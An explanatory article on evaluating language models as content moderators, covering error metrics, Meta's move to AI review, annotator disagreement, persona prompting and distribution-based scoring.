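# Evaluating large language models as content moderators: fairness, personas and disagreement among annotators

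## What does a language model moderator do, and what does its accuracy measure?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on the posts that break them. The rules typically cover things like threats, hate speech, scams and sexual solicitation. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). No workforce can read that much, so platforms have long used software to sort most of it and paid people to review the harder cases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now taking over much of that review too. Research on them has grown quickly. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collected 372 studies from January 2022 to May 2025 on language models and harmful content,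 some treating the models as a source of it and others as a means of catching it.

Researchers and companies usually judge a moderator by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match a reference label. In most datasets, that label comes from annotators, people whom researchers ask to read and classify each post. The label treated as correct, often the majority vote, is called the gold label. Annotators disagree about harmful posts often enough to make it contestable. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it counts all errors equally, even when their consequences are very different. For rare kinds of harm, a useless moderator can score higher than a useful one.

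### From a post to a verdict

A moderator model is a language model that decides whether a post breaks a rule. The operator writes down the rule, including what does and doesn't count as a violation and how to interpret its terms. The model receives the rule, an instruction that sets the format of the answer, and then the post. It generates a text reply, and ordinary software extracts the verdict from it. Flagging a post means labeling it as harmful or rule-breaking.

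Suppose a rule forbids threats of violence and a post reads "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending". A keyword filter would probably flag it. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to classify the post as a joke between friends and allow it, though it may not.

One model that works this way is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a written chain of reasoning and a decision, and that the developer revises the policy based on the results. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a software library for running such models. Its page on *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the policy becomes the system message, the standing instruction that precedes the post, and that a short added instruction makes the reply end in VIOLATION or SAFE.

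Some operators also have the model output a confidence score, so that they can pass doubtful posts to a person. This helps only if the model is calibrated, so that it is right about nine times in ten when its score is 90 percent, for example. Others have the model give a reason, which is useful to someone reviewing an appeal, although the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. The platform decides separately whether a flag deletes the post, hides it or puts it in a queue for human review.

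### General-purpose models, guards and commercial services

The older tool for this job is a classifier, a smaller model that developers train on many labelled posts to sort text into fixed categories. Its rule is implicit in those examples, so a platform that changes its policy has to collect new examples and train the classifier again. With a language model, the operator can instead edit the paragraph that states the policy.

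Any general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can moderate content with only a prompt. A guard is a model that developers have trained further for safety classification. gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard made from OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells operators to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. Clients of commercial moderation services send in posts and get back verdicts or scores, usually without seeing the model behind them. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* names Checkstep and Hive as vendors that have dominated this market.

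Models trained specially for moderation seem to do only slightly better than general ones, and not on every test. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores, a measure defined below whose maximum is 100 percent. On a moderation benchmark that OpenAI published in 2022, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9 percent and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 79.8. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of messages that users sent to chatbots, GPT-5 scored 81.0 and the guard 79.3. On an internal OpenAI benchmark with multiple policies, Maginative reports accuracies of only 46.3 percent for the guard and 43.2 for GPT-5. These models are a year old and current ones are stronger, but the same model's score still depends heavily on the test and the measure. OpenAI also conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat its guard, which can be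 slow and expensive to run.

### Meta's shift to model moderation

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the most prominent case of a platform moving this work to language models. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta described a test in which the latest language models beat both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps, wherever they had consistently outperformed current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirmed that the new tools build on large language models. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.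 In the early test results that Meta chose to publish, its systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation content as the review teams, with an error rate more than 60 percent lower.

By June the shift looked faster than "the next few years" had suggested. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) says the plan also covers advertisements. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the figure to staff, while heise online applies it to tasks. The tasks that remain are presumably the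 slow ones, so a platform could automate nine in ten tasks and still need well over a tenth of its reviewers.

Employees objected early. An insider cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a pace. In November staff took their complaints to the Guardian, which published them on the 25th. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarizes these complaints in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Staff said that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that users find it harder than before to get errors corrected and that some of the remaining teams are half their former size. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes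 than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 percent more actual violations. Meta had already given both figures by June, so either it was citing older tests or new tests had produced identical results.

Outsiders can't check either account. The staff are anonymous and describe cases without giving rates. Meta gives a rate without a test set or any counts, and the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had already urged it to share its test results (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Readers can still work out what a claim like Meta's could mean, but they need to know the different ways of counting errors.

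### Counting the errors

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 posts, of which 10 are harmful according to their gold labels. A moderator flags 20 posts, 8 harmful and 12 benign.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 (true flags) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Benign | 12 (false flags) | 978 (correctly left alone) | 990 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells. The last column gives the same measures for a moderator that never flags anything.

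| Measure | Calculation | This moderator | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all posts | 986 ÷ 1,000 = 98.6% | 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99.0% |
| Precision | true flags ÷ all flags | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | undefined |
| Recall | true flags ÷ harmful posts | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 0% |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ harmful posts | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | false flags ÷ benign posts | 12 ÷ 990 = 1.2% | 0% |
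| Macro F1 | average of the F1 scores of both classes | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.53 | 0 |

The moderator that does nothing is more accurate. It is right about all 990 benign posts and makes 10 errors, all of them misses, while the other moderator makes 14 errors, with 12 false flags and 2 misses. Violating posts are even rarer on real platforms than in this example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At that base rate, a system that never flagged any of it would be about 99.8 percent accurate.

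F1 guards against this. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Here F1 is 0.53 for the harmful class and 0.99 for the benign class. Macro F1 is the plain average of these two scores, so the 10 harmful posts count as much as the 990 benign ones.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, a moderator that flagged 20 posts at random would match the gold labels 97.04 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 98.6 percent gives a kappa of 0.53.

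Precision depends on how common harmful posts are. Research datasets often contain a far higher share of them than a real feed, because annotators' time is expensive and a random sample would be nearly all benign. If half the posts were harmful and the moderator kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would rise from 40 percent to about 98.5 percent. High precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many of the flags on a live platform will be wrong.

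The choice of denominator can also make the same errors look large or small. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about one in ten of the posts it removed was removed in error, and that these mistakes amounted to less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. The first figure concerns precision, which by mid-2026 averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. Meta estimates precision by having people re-label a sample of the content it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). The sample excludes violating posts that nobody acted on, so precision does not measure misses.

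### Reading the 13 percent

Even taken at face value, Meta's figures of 10 percent more violations found and 13 percent fewer mistakes don't settle whether users lose more or fewer legitimate posts, which is what the staff were complaining about. Meta's wording could count only wrongful removals as mistakes, or missed violations as well. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, which is roughly the precision Meta publishes for its enforcement as a whole, and miss another 300 violations. On the same posts, a system that finds 10 percent more violations catches 990 and misses 210. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, they fall from 100 to 87. If it covers both kinds of error, the total falls from 400 to 348, including 138 wrongful removals, 38 more than the humans made.

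Whether a verdict counts as a mistake also depends on the label it is compared with. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company tests a system before deployment by comparing its decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If the 13 percent comes from that procedure, it measures how much closer the system gets to senior reviewers than other reviewers do. Matching senior reviewers is a sensible goal, but this measure would count any errors they share as correct. The models have also learned from past human decisions, so some of their agreement with reviewers may come from reproducing reviewers' habits.

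Changes in how people label content can substantially change its measured prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in one quarter. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how people labelled the samples. In relative terms, the rise is larger than the 13 percent at issue. Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, which will make it harder to tell a change in the platform from a change in the model used to measure it.

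Finally, an overall error rate doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one group of posts. If 100 of the 990 benign posts in the 1,000-post example are about a particular minority, and 6 of the 12 false flags fall on them, the overall false-alarm rate is still 1.2 percent, but the rate is 6 percent for posts about the minority and 0.7 percent for the rest. Researchers often express such a gap as an odds ratio, the odds of a flag in one group divided by the odds in the other. Here that is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (6 ÷ 884), or about 9.4, where 1 would mean no difference.

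The complaint about languages other than English is compatible with a better average score. Meta's systems cover the languages that 98 percent of people online speak, up from around 80 languages before, but coverage doesn't measure accuracy. If a few large languages dominate a test, the average could improve while verdicts in smaller languages got worse. Meta's 13 percent figure and its employees' account of a "mess" could therefore both be true.

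## Why do people disagree about harmful posts, and how can a model be scored when they do?

The votes behind real gold labels are often close, though the 1,000-post example treated its labels as facts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that annotators reached a kappa of only 0.46 on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and 0.27 on GoEmotions, which labels emotions in Reddit comments. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) describes four datasets in which people rated posts on four- or five-point scales for things like violence and offensiveness. Annotators were unanimous on 36 percent of posts in one dataset, 11 percent in another and under 2 percent in the other two. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because two people who answer 3 and 4 may both want the post removed, and because unanimity is harder to reach with more annotators (one dataset has about 32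 per post). Even so, a moderator model that departs from a gold label may be agreeing with the annotators who were outvoted.

### How beliefs and identity shift the ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies of how people differ in what they find toxic, meaning hateful, abusive or offensive. In one, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people. Another five were inoffensive and written in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The last five contained swearwords but insulted no group. The participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as respect for tradition and support for unrestricted speech. A scale of racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

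Attitudes tracked the ratings of the anti-Black posts much more closely than race or gender did.

| Annotator's trait | Association with rating anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | r = −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.44 |
| Being a woman rather than a man | d = 0.34 |
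| Being Black rather than white | not significant |

A correlation r of −0.57 means that differences in racist beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in these ratings. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and a d of 0.34 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17. Black annotators found the posts more offensive than white annotators did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5 (d = 0.30). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if race made no difference.

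The evidence on African American English is weaker. People with more racist beliefs rated posts in this dialect as slightly more racist (r = 0.09), and Black and white annotators did not differ. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six annotators for each post. Conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist. But dialect may be only part of the cause, because some of these posts also contained swearwords or slurs, and the gap was widest for posts with a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

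Annotators' attitudes can carry over into moderation software. Sap and colleagues compared the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, with people's racism ratings of anti-Black posts. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for those low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call the analysis a pilot. The result is only weak evidence about Perspective API, but it is a good reason to check which annotators a moderator agrees with.

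### Differences within groups

Group averages are a poor guide to individual members, and assuming that an average describes each person in the group is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing an annotator's group helps a model that already has some of that person's own labels.

Researchers used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators, about 22 labels each. Their baseline model processed every comment with one shared component, followed by a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people at random among groups of the same sizes. If gender helped predict labels beyond the information in a person's own labels, the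 real groups should have beaten the shuffled ones, but they didn't. For women, macro F1 was 62.2 percent without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones, and no difference for any group was statistically significant.

Demographics may still matter, because this study tested only four attributes, one at a time, and left out race and politics. Sap and colleagues found politics to be among the stronger predictors. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used the same toxicity data but combined all the attributes it records, including race, political ideology, income and religion. Their best model predicted individual annotators' labels with an F1 of 0.645, against 0.543 for a model with one output layer per annotator and no demographic information. On a hate speech dataset, the figures were 0.725 and 0.608. They argue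 that about 20 labels per person are too few to train a personal output layer, which would explain why the earlier study found nothing.

That criticism of the earlier study is fair, but the new result has its own problem. When profiles combine seven or eight attributes, many fit only one or two annotators. Nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test data also appear in the training data, so the model could use a profile to identify a particular annotator and recall how that person votes. Shuffling whole profiles among annotators would show whether the improvement comes from the attributes or from identifying individuals, but the comparison of models didn't include this control. For now, the safest reading is that detailed profiles help somewhat and single attributes hardly at all. Adding one woman or one Black annotator to a panel doesn't make it represent the views of women or Black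 people in general.

### What a majority vote deletes

Suppose 40 percent of all potential annotators would flag a post. If a researcher draws three of them at random and takes the majority vote, the gold label will be "harmful" 35 percent of the time. Two research teams that each hired three people would give the post opposite gold labels in 46 percent of cases. If the post is labeled "harmful", it will look the same in the finished dataset as one that everybody flagged.

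Majority voting can also make the gold labels inconsistent, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Each annotator may always flag a certain phrase or never flag it, but because different people label different posts, a majority may flag the phrase in one post and not in the next. A model trained on the gold labels then has to learn from apparent contradictions that no individual annotator produced.

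Majority voting also discards the judgements of outnumbered annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that it typically imposes a Western, white and male perspective. But Sap and colleagues note that the creators of some hate speech datasets deliberately chose annotators with liberal views, and there a majority vote would tilt the labels in another direction. In either case, the result reflects the composition of the panel, which often depends on who happened to be recruited.

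Davani and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from each annotator's labels instead of the majority vote. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. They trained one version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the majority labels. They trained another to predict each annotator's label separately, then took the majority of its predictions. Even when both were scored against the majority labels, the second version did better, with an F1 of 59.5 percent against 57.3.

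Precision rose from 49.5 to 59.0 percent while recall fell from 68.8 to 60.0 percent, so the second model raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech. With the full data, it beat the baseline on only two of six emotion-labelling tasks. Better accuracy is therefore a weak argument for keeping the individual labels. A stronger one is that they record how the annotators split, which nobody can recover from the gold label, and anyone can still compute a majority from them.

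### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

How much people disagree also depends on what researchers ask them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views of a post, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it.

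In one experiment, 60 annotators were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Pairs of annotators in this group agreed 74 percent of the time on average, but the group's Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was only 0.20. The prescriptive group answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech and had detailed guidelines to consult. Their agreement was 94 percent and their kappa 0.78. A control group answered the prescriptive question with a short definition instead of the guidelines, and agreed no more than the descriptive group, with a kappa of 0.15.

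So the agreement came from the guidelines, since a formal-sounding question with a brief definition did not produce it. Many existing datasets resemble the control condition. Their creators neither surveyed opinions properly nor wrote a rule detailed enough to override them, and Röttger and colleagues consider these datasets unsuitable for either purpose. High agreement doesn't show that a rule is good, since 20 people can apply a bad one consistently. But people can inspect a written rule, and disagreement about it is a sign that the annotators need retraining or the text needs fixing.

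Platforms need prescriptive labels because they moderate according to a policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends them to anyone designing a moderation system. A moderator model with a policy in its prompt is doing a prescriptive task too. If researchers score it against labels that record personal opinion, its apparent error rate will mix real mistakes with cases where the annotators' opinions differ from the policy. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the guideline that each annotator relied on for each post, so that an evaluator can tell whether two people read the same clause differently or applied different clauses.

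Even a clear rule leaves the question of what exactly to ask. A natural shortcut is to ask annotators for facts, such as whether a comment contains dehumanizing speech, and let software conclude that the rule was broken. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people give different answers when someone asks them directly about the violation. The researchers invented four codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. For each they took 2,000 images or texts and collected 20 judgments per item under each of two conditions. Some participants saw only the features and reported which were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of the three. Others read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and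 then gave their reasons. (The paper calls the factual labels "descriptive", a different sense of the word from that of Röttger and colleagues.)

In all four settings, participants who were asked about facts were more likely to give answers that amounted to a violation. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Part of it may come from errors adding up across features. If people wrongly tick each feature 5 percent of the time, they will wrongly tick at least one of three about 14 percent of the time. But this can't explain the whole difference, because participants in the factual condition also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Missing context can't fully explain it either, since the difference persisted when the researchers told the factual group what the judgment was for.

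Comments are the setting closest to content moderation, and the effect there is real on average but hard to detect in individual comments. Only 3.5 percent of the comments showed a significant difference on their own, which is no more than chance could produce at the 5 percent significance level. With the added context, the figure rose to about 10 percent. In every setting, models trained on factual labels flagged more violations than people did. A company that builds its training or test labels this way should expect a stricter moderator than its reviewers would want.

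### Value differences, ambiguity and carelessness

Two people can disagree about a post because they value different things, because the post has two meanings, or because one of them wasn't paying attention. A label distribution, which gives the share of annotators who chose each possible label for one post, looks the same in all three cases.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls a post ambiguous when a reader lacks the information to settle its meaning. One example uses the words "take out" and "bitch", and could be a threat against a woman or a remark about walking a dog. A post with a slur that its target group has reclaimed is similar, because the verdict depends on who wrote it. The paper calls a post polyphonic when its meaning is clear but people still judge it differently. Readers understand "I hate boomers" but disagree on whether a generation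 can be a target of hate speech. A post can be both ambiguous and polyphonic.

When a post is ambiguous, moderators should disagree less if they can see the thread, the poster's profile or any accompanying picture. More context won't help with the boomers example, where someone has to decide whether the policy protects age groups and write that decision down.

Carelessness calls for better labelling, and one way to detect it is to show people the same item twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. That rate is high enough to cast doubt on treating every minority vote as a minority perspective. It is close to the rate at which two members of the descriptive group in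 the hate speech experiment disagreed with each other, which was 26 percent.

Still, noise can't explain most of the disagreement in that experiment. If the annotators had often answered at random, the prescriptive group could not have reached 94 percent agreement on the same tweets. The guidelines may also have made people more attentive, but the agreement more likely came from replacing 20 personal standards with one. An annotator can also change an answer without being careless, since someone who finds a post borderline may judge it differently on different days.

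Evaluations rarely distinguish between the reasons people disagree. Khurana and colleagues proposed seven things a model should do with contested inputs, from recognizing that an input is contested to expressing the range of views without overwhelming the user. They checked 64 papers against this list. Most tested whether a model predicts people's judgments accurately. One tested whether a model could identify why an input was contested. None explicitly tested whether it could tell ambiguity from a difference in perspective, and none studied how to present the disagreement to a user.

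### Scoring a model against a label distribution

Perspectivist evaluation keeps annotators' differing judgments instead of reducing them to one gold label. Researchers can compare a model with individual annotators, with groups of annotators, or with the whole label distribution. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) uses the label distribution of each demographic group.

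Their models rate a text on a five-point scale from A, "not offensive at all", to E, "very offensive". The researchers record the probability that the model gives to each of the five letters, rather than just the answer it would print. They can then compare this distribution, p, with the human distribution, q.

Comparing averages can hide differences between groups, as one of their examples shows. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment, full of swearing, about laws on what women can do with their bodies. The scale had five points, from A (entirely inoffensive) to E (very offensive). The vote counts from A to E were (0, 2, 2, 0, 0) for the men and (2, 0, 1, 0, 1) for the women. With the points spaced evenly from 0 to 1, both groups have a mean of 0.375. Yet the men all chose B or C, while two of the women chose A and one chose E.

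The earth mover's distance, or EMD, captures the difference. Picture each distribution as piles of earth on the five points. The distance is the least amount of work that turns one set of piles into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the number of steps it travels. Moving a quarter of the votes from A to B costs 0.25, and moving them from A to E costs 1. On an ordered scale the calculation is simple. Let Pₖ and Qₖ be the shares of each distribution that lie at or below point k. Then, for a scale with K points,

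EMD(p, q) = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

The distance is largest, at K − 1, when the two distributions lie entirely at opposite ends of the scale. Occhipinti and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity score, s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1), which runs from 0 to 1.

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a particular kind of person. For the Reddit comment, Llama 70B gave the five points on the scale probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01 when prompted to answer as a man, and 0.84, 0.13, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 when prompted to answer as a woman. The cumulative shares and the gaps between them are as follows.

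| | Up to A | Up to B | Up to C | Up to D | EMD | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's votes | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| Model as a man | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 | | |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Women's votes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | | |
| Model as a woman | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | | |
| Gap | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

The model matched men's ratings well when prompted to answer as a man, but matched women's less well when prompted to answer as a woman, because it put nearly all its weight on "not offensive at all" and missed the women who were offended. Without a persona, it would score about 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women, so both prompts helped here. Across the whole study, however, such prompts moved chat-trained models' ratings further from those of several minority groups.

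A score of 0.67 is low, since a model that knew nothing and gave each point a probability of 0.2 would score 0.85 against the women. Occhipinti and colleagues acknowledge that spread-out predictions score well against spread-out votes, so they also check how often the model's most likely answer is the group's most common one. The female persona is right by this second measure despite its low score on the first, because both the model and the women favoured A.

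With only four votes, the score for one post also means almost nothing. If the woman who chose E had chosen A, the same prediction would have scored 0.92. Only averages over many posts are informative. Averaging removes the luck of who happened to vote, but spread-out predictions still have an advantage, so a report of s should include the score of a flat guess for comparison.

Other measures also have defects. Xu and Jurgens note that cross-entropy, a common way to compare distributions, can penalize errors unevenly and hide differences between models. They also object that most fairness evaluations in this area report gaps between groups without defining which gaps would be unacceptable. The same objection applies to s, since somebody still has to decide whether a difference of 0.05 between two groups matters.

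### Predictions that no annotator made

Lai and colleagues look for a more extreme mismatch, in which the model gives a post a label that none of its annotators chose. They call this a ghost prediction. If five people rate a post 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, a model's answer of 4 is a ghost prediction, but an answer of 3 is not.

Lai and colleagues then measure how confident the model was, using conformal prediction. This method sets aside some labelled examples, the calibration set, and records how badly the model's probabilities fit their labels. For each new case, it computes a non-conformity score, which measures how unusual the fit is compared with the calibration set. A high score indicates uncertainty. They compute a separate score for the model against each annotator's label, so the votes are never combined.

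The researchers tested four small models, two Llamas and two Qwens with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the four datasets mentioned at the start. The models tended to be less certain where annotators disagreed more, as one would hope. The larger models generally made fewer ghost predictions, which are labels that every annotator rejected, but were more confident in the ones they made. A platform that sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would therefore miss some of these errors. Current moderator models are far larger, and it is unclear whether the pattern continues at their scale.

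The rate of ghost predictions is hard to compare across datasets. In the dataset with 32 annotators per post, the annotators of a post together chose 92 percent of the scale points on average, so random guessing would produce a ghost prediction only about 8 percent of the time. In the dataset of violent content, which has about six annotators per post, random guessing would produce one 65 percent of the time.

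The paper's "ghost annotator" is a profile of the model, built from the quartiles of its non-conformity scores on ghost predictions. The researchers built similar profiles for human annotators in the one dataset with balanced demographics and measured how close each was to the model's profile. By chance, a quarter of any group should be among the closest quarter of annotators. When the model's profile came from one of the other three datasets, about 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were in that closest quarter, compared with about 22 percent of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. The figures were nearly identical for all four models, and the researchers suspect a shared bias in the text the models learned from.

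That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The group of young African men has 169 members, so the shortfall is about six people. When the model's profile came from the same dataset as the annotators', which is the more direct comparison, the pattern held for only two of the four models. Each profile has only three numbers, so the profiles may come out alike for every model. Similar uncertainty profiles also don't show that a model and a person chose the same labels. The framework's more dependable contribution is the ghost prediction, which is easy to compute and identifies errors that differences in the annotators' values can't explain.

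### One post, one decision

One view is that the distribution of annotators' labels interests social scientists but is of little use to moderators. However annotators split, a platform has to either leave a post up or act on it, and its policy, not the annotators' vote, is supposed to determine which.

The objection is right about opinion surveys. If a policy lists age among the characteristics it protects, a post attacking an age group breaks the policy even if most people don't mind the post. A model that reproduced the public's divided feelings about such posts would apply the wrong standard. The objection is also right that distribution scoring suits probabilities better than verdicts. With only two labels, s reduces to 1 minus the gap between the model's probability of flagging and the share of annotators who flagged. A firm verdict's score is therefore the share of annotators who agree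 with it, so no decision on a post that splits people 60 to 40 can score above 0.6.

A platform that has to decide what to do with a post can still use the split among its annotators. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, two annotators disagreed 6 percent of the time even with detailed guidelines, and no guidelines anticipate every post. When they don't cover a case, the platform needs another way to decide. Balagopalan and colleagues compare this to courts requiring a unanimous jury. A majority vote is one such procedure, with the threshold set at 50 percent, often by default. A platform that keeps the distribution of annotators' votes could require 80 percent of them to call a post harmful before deleting it, but only 40 percent before adding a warning.

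Disagreement among a model's predicted annotators can also help decide which posts a person should review. Davani and colleagues measured it as the number of yes votes times the number of no votes, divided by the square of the total. This is 0 when all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Disagreement averaged 0.049 where the model's final verdict matched the majority label and 0.170 where it didn't. Among posts the model didn't flag, it averaged 0.040 for the benign ones and 0.141 for the missed hate speech. Sending the most divided cases to a person would therefore catch many of the errors, but not all, because the predicted annotators agreed fully on some of them.

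## How can models with similar accuracy fail differently?

Two moderators with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, even when nobody disputes the gold labels, because flagging a harmless post lowers accuracy as much as missing a harmful one.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7 percent of them unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation service uses an image classifier from the vendor Hive for some kinds of harm and human moderators for others. The service raised no false flags in this sample but caught only 12 percent of the unsafe posts. Google's Gemini 3.5, with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, caught 67 percent, and 55 percent of its flags were correct.

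At those rates, in 1,000 posts of which 27 are unsafe, the service would miss about 24 unsafe posts, while Gemini would miss about 9 and wrongly flag about 15 safe ones. Both make about 24 errors and have an accuracy of 97.6 percent, but the service leaves nearly all the unsafe posts up. The sample is small, so one unsafe post changes recall by about 4 percentage points. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) put the service's recall at 22 percent in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*.

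### The design of Safety-Flag

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared 13 models on the same test items. Hu took seven public benchmarks and turned each into a choice between flagging an item and leaving it alone. They cover very different material:

- BeaverTails has prompts to chatbots paired with responses.
- XSTest has harmless prompts that look dangerous, alongside harmful ones.
- Ethics describes moral and immoral actions.
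- WildGuard includes prompts that try to trick a chatbot.
- Aegis labels chatbot interactions using a detailed list of harms.
- ToxiChat has offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups, including toxic ones without slurs and harmless mentions of an identity.

Each benchmark contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. A test with only harmful items would reward a model for flagging everything. On a balanced test,

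accuracy = 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate) ÷ 2.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, a model with a false-alarm rate of 30 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent is 80 percent accurate, and so is a model with the two rates reversed.

The 13 models are six general-purpose models with downloadable weights, four guards and three reference models that Hu added for context. Hu ranks five of the general-purpose models and leaves out the sixth, Qwen2.5-32B, because it ran only once and at mixed numerical precision. The ranked models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are about two years old or more, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often the best current moderators err.

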